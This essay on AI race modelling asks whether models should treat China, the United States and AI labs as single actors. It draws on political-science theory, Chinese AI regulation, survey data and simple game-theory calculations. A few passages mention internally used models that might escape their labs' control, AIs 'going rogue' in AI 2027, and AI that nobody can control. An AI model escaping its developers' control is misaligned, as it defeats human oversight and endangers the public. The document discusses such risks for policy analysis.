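Race models that treat each state as a single actor leave out voters, courts and unions in both the United States and China. American readers can correct for this in their own country because they see its politicians, companies and judges quarrelling every day, but few of them see the equivalent quarrels in China.

### Three accounts of one crisis

The best-known criticism of the assumption came from Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, in a 1969 article and a 1971 book, *Essence of Decision*. He explained the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 in three ways.

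In Graham Allison's rational-actor model, the Soviet Union puts nuclear missiles in Cuba to serve its aims, such as making up for the larger American arsenal. The United States responds with a naval blockade because that is firmer than a protest and less dangerous than an air strike.

In the organisational-process model, a government is a collection of large organisations that follow routines. This explains why the Soviets shipped missiles to Cuba in great secrecy but then built the launch sites without camouflage. The sites followed the same layout the Soviets used at home, so American analysts recognised them in aerial photographs. A single planner would probably not have hidden the shipments and then left the sites exposed, but construction crews might have left them exposed if they built every site by the same manual.

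In the governmental-politics model, decisions result from bargaining between officials who want different things. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American military chiefs wanted an air strike, the defence secretary argued for a blockade, and President Kennedy first leaned towards bombing.

Allison thought the rational-actor model was useful as a first approximation, and some critics thought he should have relied on it more. Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that a president chooses his senior officials and can overrule them, so they bargain only over the decisions he leaves to them. People who treat China as one actor can make much the same argument about the Communist Party's leaders.

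### Fragmented authoritarianism

*Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's study of the country's energy projects, found that authority below the top leaders was divided between ministries and provinces. Many of these held the same rank and could not give each other orders, so a project needed agreement from all of them. Scholars call this pattern "fragmented authoritarianism". For example, officials argued for decades about the Three Gorges Dam, which would protect cities downstream from floods but submerge towns upstream. When the national legislature approved the dam in 1992, about a third of the delegates did not vote for it.

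Andrew Mertha argued in 2009 that outsiders could exploit divisions within the Chinese government. Journalists and environmental groups found allies in the environment agency, for example, and in 2004 the premier suspended plans for dams on the Nu River.

Since Xi Jinping took power in 2012, many scholars have doubted that the description still fits. Xi abolished presidential term limits and moved decisions from ministries to party commissions that he or his allies lead. In 2018, Susan Shirk described the change as a return to personal rule. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* finds a similar shift in China's approach to AI, from early fragmentation to more centralisation. But centralisation determines who wins only in disputes that reach the top leaders, and most disputes about chatbots and taxis don't.

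### One China in American writing

Allison himself later wrote about China in the language of his rational-actor model. In *Is China Beating the US to AI Supremacy?* (2020), Allison and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called AI an "existential priority" for the party-led autocracy and a race that the United States "can and must win". In *The Great Tech Rivalry* (2021), Allison, Klyman and colleagues described China's "whole-of-society approach", which leaves little room for parts of society to disagree.

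Fiction about the race also treats China as a single actor. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a critical essay, quotes a passage of *AI 2027* about whether "the two countries" could halt research if somebody found evidence of AIs going rogue.

Treating China as a single actor can hide who is doing what. If an analyst writes that China is getting around American export controls on chips, she may mean smugglers, companies that buy chips just below the legal limit, or ministries that pay for Chinese substitutes. The ministries want the companies to stop depending on American chips, but the companies would often rather keep buying them. A threat or offer that influences one group may have no effect on another.

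### A steadier China in a role-playing game

Intelligence Rising, the role-playing game described earlier, gives some apparent support for treating China as a single actor. Its facilitators report in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* that China was "generally more consistent and rational" than the United States in reducing risks. Over the years, they became more accepting of the idea of China winning a race, provided that an agreement protected Western states.

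The rules would produce much of this result whatever the players did, because the facilitators list no event for China comparable to the American team's regular elections. Suppose each election has a 50% chance of changing the governing party, and a new party always abandons the old one's agreements. An American agreement then has a 25% chance of surviving two elections, while the Chinese team faces no equivalent dice roll. The facilitators also generally treat nationalising a company as acceptable in China, while the American team may have to pass extra checks to do so.

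The players also tended to treat China as a single actor. Those playing the Chinese government and a Chinese company usually sat at one table and planned together, although the facilitators had presented them as separate teams and hadn't told them to cooperate. Of the 43 games, 34 took place in Europe or the United States, one in Singapore and eight online. The facilitators found that their mostly Western players were more comfortable playing Western actors, and they doubt that confident portrayals were accurate.

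The facilitators may still be right that the real China is steadier. Xi has been in charge since 2012, while American AI policy changed abruptly in January 2025. But China also changes course abruptly. In December 2022 the government dropped its strict Covid controls within weeks, after protests in several cities and with local budgets exhausted. A fairer version of the game would test whether China still looked steadier when its team had to roll for a purge, a property crash or a fight over the succession.

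### How the 2023 rules on chatbots got softer

Real rule-making is a better test. On 11 April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI. The draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate and their chatbots' output true, which no developer could do. If a model produced banned content, the company would have had three months to retrain it so that it couldn't do so again.

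Chinese scholars and companies publicly criticised the draft. The final rules, published in July, required companies to "take effective measures" to improve the quality of their data rather than guarantee it. They dropped the three-month deadline and the specific fines, no longer covered systems that a company used internally or was still researching, and added passages encouraging innovation. The internet regulator had issued the draft alone, but six other bodies signed the final version, including the state planning agency and the science ministry.

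Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has traced several Chinese AI rules back through ministries, universities and companies. He found that Tencent had promoted the term "deep synthesis" as a more neutral name for deepfakes before regulators adopted it in their rules.

The softening has two plausible explanations. Ministries responsible for growth may have bargained with the regulator responsible for censorship, as Lieberthal and Oksenberg would expect. Or the top leaders, worried about a weak economy, may have told the regulator to relax the rules. The additional signatures are evidence of bargaining, but outsiders can't check this against internal records. In either case, a modeller who took the April draft as China's position would have been wrong by July.

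The requirement that chatbots uphold "core socialist values" stayed in every revision. Scholars and companies could bargain over the cost of compliance, but apparently not over political control.

In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke treat the Chinese government's work since 2023 on a general AI law as a sign of its commitment to safety. But the State Council, China's cabinet, left the law out of its 2025 legislative plan after including it in 2023 and 2024.

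### Beijing, the provinces and the companies

The central government wants growth, social stability and independence from foreign technology. Local officials want investment and projects that will help their careers, so many back the same fashionable industries. In July 2025 the state press published a complaint by Xi, who asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. By then, provinces had built many data centres that were largely idle. Xi would have had no reason to complain if the provinces simply carried out his wishes.

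Chinese companies have their own aims, which can conflict with the government's. In 2025 regulators discouraged them from buying Nvidia's chips, which many preferred to Chinese ones. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with official encouragement, ran into technical problems and went back to Nvidia's for training.

### Drivers, dismissed workers and chatbot companions

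Ordinary people in China can't vote out the government or form independent unions, but they can complain, petition and sue.

In the summer of 2024, Baidu was running several hundred robotaxis in Wuhan, some at fares far below those of ordinary taxis. A local taxi company published a letter asking the authorities to limit them, saying they were taking its drivers' livelihoods. Residents complained that the cars stopped without reason and blocked traffic. The complaints spread nationally online, but the service, which the city had promoted, continued. A strike would have given Wuhan's taxi drivers little leverage, since passengers would have switched to Baidu. Their best hope was that officials would fear unrest, which in a model would make the drivers a constraint on the city rather than a player.

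Individual workers have had more success in disputes over automation. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man who had collected map data by hand until his employer automated the job and dismissed him. Chinese law allows dismissal when a major change in circumstances makes a contract impossible to perform. The arbitrators held that the employer had chosen to adopt AI, so it couldn't count the adoption as such a change. A court in Hangzhou later ruled for a worker who had refused a lower-paid job after AI took over his tasks.

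These rulings make it more expensive to replace people with AI, which is at odds with the government's campaign to put AI into every industry. Chinese courts answer to the party, and officials publicise model cases to tell employers how to behave, so the rulings may reflect the leaders' own fear of unemployment rather than defiance by the courts. Even so, the workers decided to sue, and a model that treats China as a single actor leaves out their decision.

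China's rules on human-like AI, which took effect on 15 July 2026, look more like the work of a single actor. They cover chatbots that imitate human personalities and emotional relationships. A draft from December 2025 would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a human take over if a user talked of suicide. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the effective date approached. There is little sign that users attached to those agents had any say.

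### Asking the Chinese public

The survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* shows how far reported opinion in China differs from reported opinion elsewhere. In December 2025 a polling company questioned 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that AI needs regulation, then repeatedly chose between two hypothetical proposals. The proposals differed in whether they promoted safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

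| | China | United States | All seven countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average support for regulation (out of 7) | 5.59 | 5.40 | 5.28 |
| Spread of answers (standard deviation) | 1.00 | 1.59 | 1.63 |
| Safety or innovation | Safety, but not statistically significant | Safety | Safety |
| Governments or firms | Governments | Governments | Governments |
| National or international rules | National | No clear preference | International |

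On average, Chinese respondents supported regulation more strongly than those in any other country, and they had the strongest preference for government over firms. They were also the only group to prefer national rules. If these answers are sincere, an international agreement on AI might start with less public support in the two countries that matter most to it than in Britain or Germany.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the survey's Chinese results. Forty-six per cent of the Chinese sample was highly educated, whereas about a fifth of Chinese adults had been to college, according to the 2020 census. The pollsters weighted the answers to correct for such imbalances, but they gave no Chinese respondent a weight below 0.75, so highly educated people must still make up at least 34.5% of the weighted sample. Chinese respondents also rated every proposal more highly than people elsewhere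 did, which probably reflects how they tend to answer surveys rather than a difference in views.

People may also hide opinions that could get them into trouble. In 2024 Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick published experiments on this in China. More than 90% of people expressed support for the party when asked directly, but support fell to between about 50% and 70% when the method concealed each person's answer. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* doesn't list self-censorship among its three limitations. Self-censorship matters most for the choice between governments and firms, since preferring the government is the safe answer, and less for the choice between safety and innovation, because the party endorses both.

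### How the race took hold in Washington

The idea of an AI race between two countries is fairly recent. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding noted in *Beyond The AI Arms Race* (2018) that a Google search for "AI arms race" would have found fewer than 300 results before 2016, but found more than 50,000 by 2018.

The turning point was 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That November, Schmidt predicted that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), an early commentary from the Washington security think tank CNAS, built on his warning and gave the plan's deadline as 2025 instead of 2030.

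Technology companies soon began using the race to argue against regulation. The AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* collects examples from 2017 to 2023. In 2018 Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg argued that privacy rules would put American firms behind Chinese ones. The next year his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, said that nobody was going to break up China's technology companies. In 2021 twelve former security officials warned that antitrust bills would help China, and reporters found that all twelve had ties to big technology companies. AI Now's *US-China AI Race* (2023) concludes that industry and security figures increasingly used the race to resist regulation. AI Now campaigns against these companies' power and chose its examples accordingly, but the statements it quotes are public.

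Some of the talk went beyond competition to claims of a secret race for artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

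Schmidt then chaired a government commission on AI, which recommended in its 2021 report much more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China. After ChatGPT appeared, several administration officials came to believe that AGI was close and that the first country to reach it might stay ahead permanently. In 2024 Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both published essays urging democracies to reach AGI first. That November, Schmidt told a forum chaired by Allison that the United States was falling behind, The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported.

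The idea of an AI race with China outlasted the change of president, but the goal changed. Trump's advisers cared less about AGI and more about getting the world to use American technology. Nvidia could therefore argue that America would win by selling chips to China, while Anthropic argued that it would win by withholding them. Since the idea of a race can be used to support either policy, it gives officials very little help in choosing between them.

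People who profit from a belief may still hold it sincerely, and it may still be true. Transformer allows for this and discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy.

Talk of a race can also affect the debate inside China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published a plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. This is one person's remark, but a model that treats each state as a single actor can't represent the effect it describes.

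### Do China's leaders want AGI?

China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative of 2025, aims to spread AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only in a promise to "explore development paths" towards it. Transformer also found no move to bring the country's computing power under central control, though a state project on the scale that Americans fear would need this. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is near. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind much of the Transformer article, so the two assessments aren't independent.

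Some evidence points the other way. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, called for attention to the development of general AI. Beijing's city government published measures to promote it the following month. DeepSeek's founder says AGI is his goal, and Alibaba's chief executive has talked of superintelligence. But the Chinese term for AGI can also mean simply "general-purpose AI", so an economic plan that uses the term may have a more modest aim than a lab that uses it.

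The two governments again used different language after the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi. The Americans announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement, according to The Express Tribune, called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI and at least one city has encouraged them, but on balance the national leadership hasn't committed itself to that goal. A secret programme would leave little public trace, but one large enough to compete would need chips and electricity on a scale that is hard to hide. The leaders could also change their minds, and Aschenbrenner expects them to.

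### When the party overrides everyone else

That possibility is the best reason to keep the assumption. Lieberthal and Oksenberg wrote about divisions below the top, and united leaders who care enough about an issue can usually end the bargaining. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, an online-finance company, two days before what would have been the largest such sale in history. In July 2021 the government banned profit-making tutoring in school subjects, which quickly destroyed most of a huge industry. No American president could do either. If China's leaders saw AGI as decisive, they could take over the leading labs, and the aims of Baidu, Wuhan or a dismissed map worker would hardly matter. A modeller interested only in the last months of a race might therefore lose little by treating China as one player.

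But the party is much better at stopping things than at building them. China's leaders have wanted advanced chips for years. In 2017 a company called HSMC started a chip factory in Wuhan, with local government backing and plans to invest about $20 billion. The project collapsed before commercial production began. The leaders' wishes had given local officials a reason to approve a project that few of them could judge.

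Leaders also can't override what they don't know about. In 2016 officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into air-quality monitors to make the city's air look cleaner to Beijing. Local officials would be similarly tempted to hide violations of an AI treaty. If ten provinces hosted large data centres, and each had an independent 5% chance per year of hiding a forbidden training run, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be about 40%, even if Xi meant to keep every promise. Putnam would call this involuntary defection, but an American president who assumes that China acts as one would think Beijing had broken the treaty on purpose.

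## The case for modelling labs and states alone

Treating China as one player may do little harm in a model of a race's last months. Defenders of race models make a similar case for leaving out the public in every country. They argue that a few organisations control everything that matters, that governments already act for their citizens, and that good models are simple. They add that the decisive steps may come too fast for outsiders to respond, and that restraint in one country only lets another win.

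### Concentration

The argument from concentration has three steps:

1. Training the most capable models takes enormous computing power and rare skills.
2. A handful of organisations have both.
3. So those organisations, and the governments that can command them, decide what gets built.

Abiri (2025) is a critic of racing, but the figures in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* support the first two steps. The United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. In 2024 private investors put $109 billion into American AI and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI. OpenAI estimates that a single five-gigawatt data centre could cost $100 billion. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) adds that as banks, hospitals and schools adopt AI, the firms that control the underlying models take on roles that used to belong to public institutions.

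Step 1 holds only for the newest models. The cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022, according to Abiri. But a race to be first is about the newest models, so this objection weakens the argument only a little. Step 2 is weaker because a lab's researchers, unlike its chips, can leave. A third of workers with AI skills and one to five years' experience had changed jobs within a year, according to a 2024 report that Abiri cites.

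The main weakness is step 3. One court order or one staff walkout would matter a good deal if only five companies could build a leading model, and hardly at all if a thousand could. Concentration is a reason to model a few labs individually, but it also makes anyone who can withhold something from those labs more important.

### Representation

A modeller who adds voters to a model of two democracies may count them twice. Politicians who defy voters lose office, so a government's payoffs already reflect what voters want. President Trump, for example, tried in December 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, but by March 2026 he was embracing some regulation. The opinion piece *AI and Its Discontents*, published by Dispatches, attributes the change to public discontent before the midterms. A modeller could represent this change without including voters, by giving the president a higher payoff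 for winning elections.

Modelling labs and states alone works only if the public affects labs solely through the national government. But an author's lawsuit, a town's refusal to host a data centre and a researcher's resignation all affect a lab in other ways, and the government may even take the lab's side.

The case also requires the government's payoffs to match the public's wishes. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. In Britain, 89% wanted an independent regulator with real powers, and 84% worried that the government cared more about the technology industry than about public safety. Neither government had done what these majorities wanted. A defender can fairly reply that payoffs should reflect what voters will punish, which may be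 much less than what they tell pollsters they want. But the punishment politicians expect also changes. If Dispatches is right, a model would have needed to give the president different payoffs in December and March.

Even a government that wanted to follow the public exactly might be unable to. Suppose that voters divide into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
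|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | Race | Regulate | Pause |
| Moderates | Regulate | Pause | Race |
| Opponents of half measures | Pause | Race | Regulate |

Two thirds of these voters prefer racing to regulating, two thirds prefer regulating to pausing, and two thirds prefer pausing to racing. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. No single ranking of the three policies represents this public, so the outcome depends on the order of the votes. If legislators first choose between racing and regulating, racing wins that vote and then loses to pausing. If they start with regulating and pausing, the final winner is racing. A real public may not split this way, but if it does, the modeller has to know who decides the order of the votes.

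### Parsimony

The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic defence of unrealistic assumptions in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that people should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. In his example, a theory that assumes an expert billiards player works out the angles with formulas will predict the player's shots well, even though he calculates nothing.

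Kenneth Waltz applied a similar standard to states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He treated each state as a single actor that wants at least to survive, and left out its domestic politics. This let him explain why very different states behave alike, for instance by balancing against a powerful rival. He compared his approach to the economics of markets, which can explain how firms respond to competition without describing what happens inside each one. Waltz still thought domestic politics mattered. In 1967 he had published a book about its effects on British and American foreign policy, but he considered those effects a separate question.

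Simple models are also more practical. Two players with two options each can produce four outcomes, so the modeller has to choose eight payoffs. With seven players, there are 128 outcomes and 896 payoffs. Nobody could estimate most of those payoffs, and a modeller could adjust them to get almost any result. A two-player model can show clearly why two states might both race when neither wants to.

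Friedman's standard is hard to apply to AI because it requires predictions that can be checked, and nobody has yet finished a race to superintelligence. When Pham and colleagues compared an evolutionary race model with the choices of human volunteers, the large effect it predicted didn't appear. In 1992 the philosopher Daniel Hausman compared the problem to buying a used car. A buyer looks under the bonnet because she doesn't already know how the car will perform in every condition she cares about. A modeller who applies a theory to a situation that has never occurred has the same reason to examine its assumptions.

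Friedman himself wanted a theory to specify when it works. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum is accurate enough for a ball dropped from a roof, because air resistance has little effect on the ball, but it fails badly for a feather. Race modellers who leave out the public likewise need to explain when its effect is small enough to ignore.

Critics of Waltz's theory pointed out that it did not predict the end of the Cold War, when domestic reform under Mikhail Gorbachev helped to change Soviet policy abroad. His defenders replied that a theory of the international system was never meant to predict such decisions or their timing. Race modellers could say the same of their models, but many people consult those models to learn what to do and how soon.

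### Speed and secrecy

A lab that automates its own research might turn a slight lead into a decisive one within weeks, and outsiders might not know until afterwards. Copyright lawsuits take years, and the next American presidential election is in November 2028. Social movements can be slower still. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* recounts that British campaigners formed a committee against the slave trade in 1787, won a ban in 1807, and needed about three more decades to abolish slavery itself.

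Secrecy makes the problem worse. In ChinaTalk's interview *How AI becomes a political crisis*, Anton Leicht argues that the most frightening scenarios involve models that labs use only internally, which might be stolen or escape the labs' control. Rules with public support tend to restrict products on sale, which may encourage labs to keep their most dangerous models in-house.

But this argument assumes that outsiders can act only through slow institutions. OpenAI's staff got their chief executive back within five days in 2023. Leicht told ChinaTalk that banks were alarmed by the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, and contacted the Treasury. An administration that had publicly committed to leaving AI alone then suddenly intervened. His account relies on press reports, but if it is right, companies outside the race changed a government's policy without a lawsuit or an election.

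Earlier decisions by the public also affect the final weeks. Towns and legislatures help determine how many chips a lab has by then, whether its staff can safely report a danger, and whom it has to notify. A modeller can take all this as given when studying only the final weeks, but not when explaining how the labs got there. The public can also influence a lab before reacting to it, if the lab hides its progress for fear of a reaction.

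### Rivalry

Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", and not to burden American developers with European-style rules. In its strongest form, the argument goes like this:

1. Voters and courts in one country can slow only that country's labs.
2. Rivals abroad won't slow down in response.
3. So powerful AI will arrive at about the same time anyway, and restraint will change only who builds it.

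Even if all this is true, it is a poor reason to leave the public out of a model. Who wins is one of the main questions in race models, so they should include the public if it can change the winner.

Restraint also changes the chance of disaster in the race models. When every team in Armstrong and colleagues' model knows every capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. Suppose enmity is 1 and an American lab leads a Chinese one by 0.5. The American lab then chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If American courts reduce the lab's capability by 0.2, its lead shrinks to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If they reduce it by 0.6, the Chinese lab leads by 0.1 and the chance is 90%. This result supports people who fear restraint in one country alone, but a modeller can find it only by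 including whoever imposes the restraint.

The argument from rivalry needs a separate answer when it is offered as advice to governments. Abiri calls the policy it recommends the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three assumptions.

One assumption is that a burst of speed will produce a lasting lead. Abiri points to Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two chatbots. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. If rivals can catch up in months, a country that slows down for safety should be able to catch up too. But users' votes are a poor guide to which lab will automate research first, and the figures stop in early 2025. If finishing first is decisive, a lead of one month may be enough. Abiri accepts that the value of a short lead depends on what the leader can do with it.

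The policy also assumes that safety rules slow labs down enough to matter. Abiri replies that good rules can speed companies up. IBM reported that common standards for recording where data came from cut its clearance time for outside data by 58%. In Britain, firms that tested financial products under a regulator's supervision reached the market 40% sooner. The median American drug review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992.

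Most of this evidence comes from other industries. Drug reviews also got faster partly because companies began paying fees to fund them, so the figures show that a well-funded regulator is quicker than a poorly funded one, but not that regulation is quicker than no regulation. One of Abiri's examples also weakens his argument. He notes that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by roughly six months, to show that Chinese labs face rules too, but that delay is about as long as some of the leads he describes as fleeting.

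Finally, racing has to add more security than it removes. Abiri argues that hasty deployment spreads tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, that rivals soon get the same capabilities anyway, and that in the long run it could produce AI that nobody can control. The last point is his best reply because a country that wins the race with an AI it can't control is no safer, regardless of how quickly rivals catch up or how much the rules slow anyone down.

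### Leicht's case against a movement

Leicht's essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* is about what campaigners should do, not what models should contain. Leicht doesn't dispute the public's influence, and credits it with the Senate's 2025 rejection of the proposed ban on state AI laws.

Leicht's first worry is that a mass movement needs a simple demand that stays the same, whereas useful AI policy changes with the technology. A movement formed around a pause at GPT-4's level would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because road deaths gave them a common measure of success. AI safety campaigners have no such measure, so he expects their movement to drift towards more popular causes, such as hostility to big technology companies.

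He also thinks that organising a movement can make genuine public concern look fake. Politicians don't care much about 5,000 campaigners as voters, but may treat them as a sign of a wider mood. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a senator thinks there is a 30% chance that the public is really angry about AI. If a large protest is 80% likely when people are angry and 20% likely when they aren't, seeing one should raise her estimate to 63%. But if donors can pay organisers to fill a square, a protest might be 70% likely even if people aren't angry. The same protest should then raise her estimate only to 33%.

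Politicians can also come to suspect the experts whom the same donors fund. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accuses people from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, of building a fake grassroots movement. This is the attack Leicht predicted, though The Dossier is a partisan outlet and its accusation may be wrong.

Leicht would prefer several narrow groups, each speaking for people it can plausibly represent, such as artists, workers or young people. He sees Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse, as the example to follow.

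His critics reply that expert lobbying has already failed. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* cites California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and hire outside auditors. Leading AI companies opposed even this fairly modest bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. But Newsom signed a narrower law the following year without a mass movement behind it, which gives Leicht's view some support.

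Other critics doubt that campaigners can choose whether a movement exists. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* argues that a populist movement is coming regardless, so the question is how to use it. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First makes a similar point in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He expects that Congress will act on AI in some form and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. Transformer adds that extinction comes last among the public's worries about AI, so people concerned about it may need allies to get it onto the agenda.

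The midterms partly support these critics. Data centres became a major issue, though Leicht had told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't be surprised if the elections were fairly quiet on AI. But he also doubted that catastrophic risk would become a big political issue, and so far it hasn't.

Some popular bills do address safety. A reader commenting on *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* points out that Senator Sanders's proposed data-centre moratorium would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable protections, including against existential risks.

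Evidence on radical protesters is mixed. Insulate Britain blocked major roads and was unpopular, but researchers at Social Change Lab credit it with drawing attention to home insulation and so helping more moderate groups win policy changes. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates if people see them as separate, but he doubts that people will see AI safety groups that way. A group that is open to everyone also can't control who is associated with it. In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man over a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's house. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, which condemned the attack and all violence.

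Leicht makes a good case against a movement that donors build from scratch. That case applies much less to people who are already organising over their jobs or electricity bills, and who will continue even if AI safety groups stay away.

### When leaving the public out is harmless

In the two-lab game, a penalty *p* makes a lab careful only if it is greater than 1, the gain from going fast. But the penalty may come too late. If *r* is the chance that the race is still undecided when the penalty arrives, and nobody can punish the winner afterwards, the lab will be careful only when

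*p* × *r* > 1.

A modeller can therefore leave the public out as a player without getting the labs' choices wrong if any one of three conditions holds.

**The response is small.** If the penalty *p* is always below 1, the labs go fast with or without it. This threshold depends on how much a lab gains by going fast. A penalty of 0.9 changes nothing here, but if going fast were worth only 0.1 more than being careful, a penalty of 0.2 would make both labs careful.

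A model of labs and states alone can work if everyone else's response is stable and nobody acts to change it. If the penalty *p* for going fast is fixed at 1.5, both labs will be careful, and the modeller can subtract 1.5 from the payoff for going fast without modelling where the penalty comes from. But if a lab can change the penalty, Lucas's objection applies. Suppose the lab can halve it by spending 0.2 on lobbying and advertising. Going fast then lowers the lab's payoff by only 0.95 (0.75 in penalty plus 0.2 in spending), so it goes fast.

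**The response arrives too late.** If *r* is close to 0, even a huge penalty has no effect. For this argument to hold, the winner must be beyond the reach of courts and voters by the time the penalty arrives, or believe that it will be. A delay alone isn't enough, because a lab that expects to be penalised after the race may still be careful.

### A race of months and a build-out of five years

Whether it is enough to model labs and states alone can depend heavily on the question. The answer may be different for who will win a race that is likely to end within months than for how AI companies will expand over about five years.

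Suppose that the short race has a 10% chance of ending each month, which gives it a 72% chance of being over within a year. The build-out has a 2% chance of reaching a decisive point each month, or 70% within five years. In both, the public can impose a penalty of 3 on a lab that goes fast, after a delay that depends on who acts. The table shows what the penalty is worth to the lab at the start, *p* × *r*. (The penalty and the probabilities are invented, and the delays are rough.)

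| Response | Delay | Short race | Five-year build-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab staff walk out | 1 month | 2.70 | 2.94 |
| A state halts permits | 6 months | 1.59 | 2.66 |
| Voters elect a new president | 24 months | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| A court rules against the lab | 36 months | 0.07 | 1.45 |

Any value above 1 makes the lab careful. To have that effect, the penalty must arrive within about ten months in the short race, or about four and a half years in the build-out.

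In a race that lasts months, a modeller can safely leave out elections and most lawsuits because they come too late. A state that stops issuing permits could act in time, but its effect would probably be small, since labs would mostly use data centres they already had. General opinion has little time to change, so it can be a fixed number in the model. A good model of this race would include the labs' own employees as well as labs and states. Employees can act within days, their refusal could stop a lab, and what they do depends on what they expect their employer and its rivals to do.

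The public can still respond in time to affect the build-out, however, because the five years from the end of 2026 include a presidential election, another set of midterms and enough time for appeal courts to rule.

The public's response is also unstable. *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) describes AI as gaining salience among American voters faster than any other issue, and both the industry and its opponents are spending money to influence those voters.

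It is harder to judge whether the response is small. So far, local opposition has mostly delayed data centres or moved them elsewhere. But Leicht told ChinaTalk that the United States was running short of sites where developers could get power quickly. Each refusal does more harm to a developer with fewer alternatives. Allies such as Australia could supply some sites, but their governments and voters could then withhold them too. A model of the build-out that included only labs and states would leave out people who may well change its result.

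Nobody knows which of these races is under way, so a lab's choice depends on which one it expects. Suppose the only penalty it faces is the court ruling after three years. If it thinks there is more than about a one in three chance that the race is the short one, it will go fast. It may then face the ruling while the race is still undecided.
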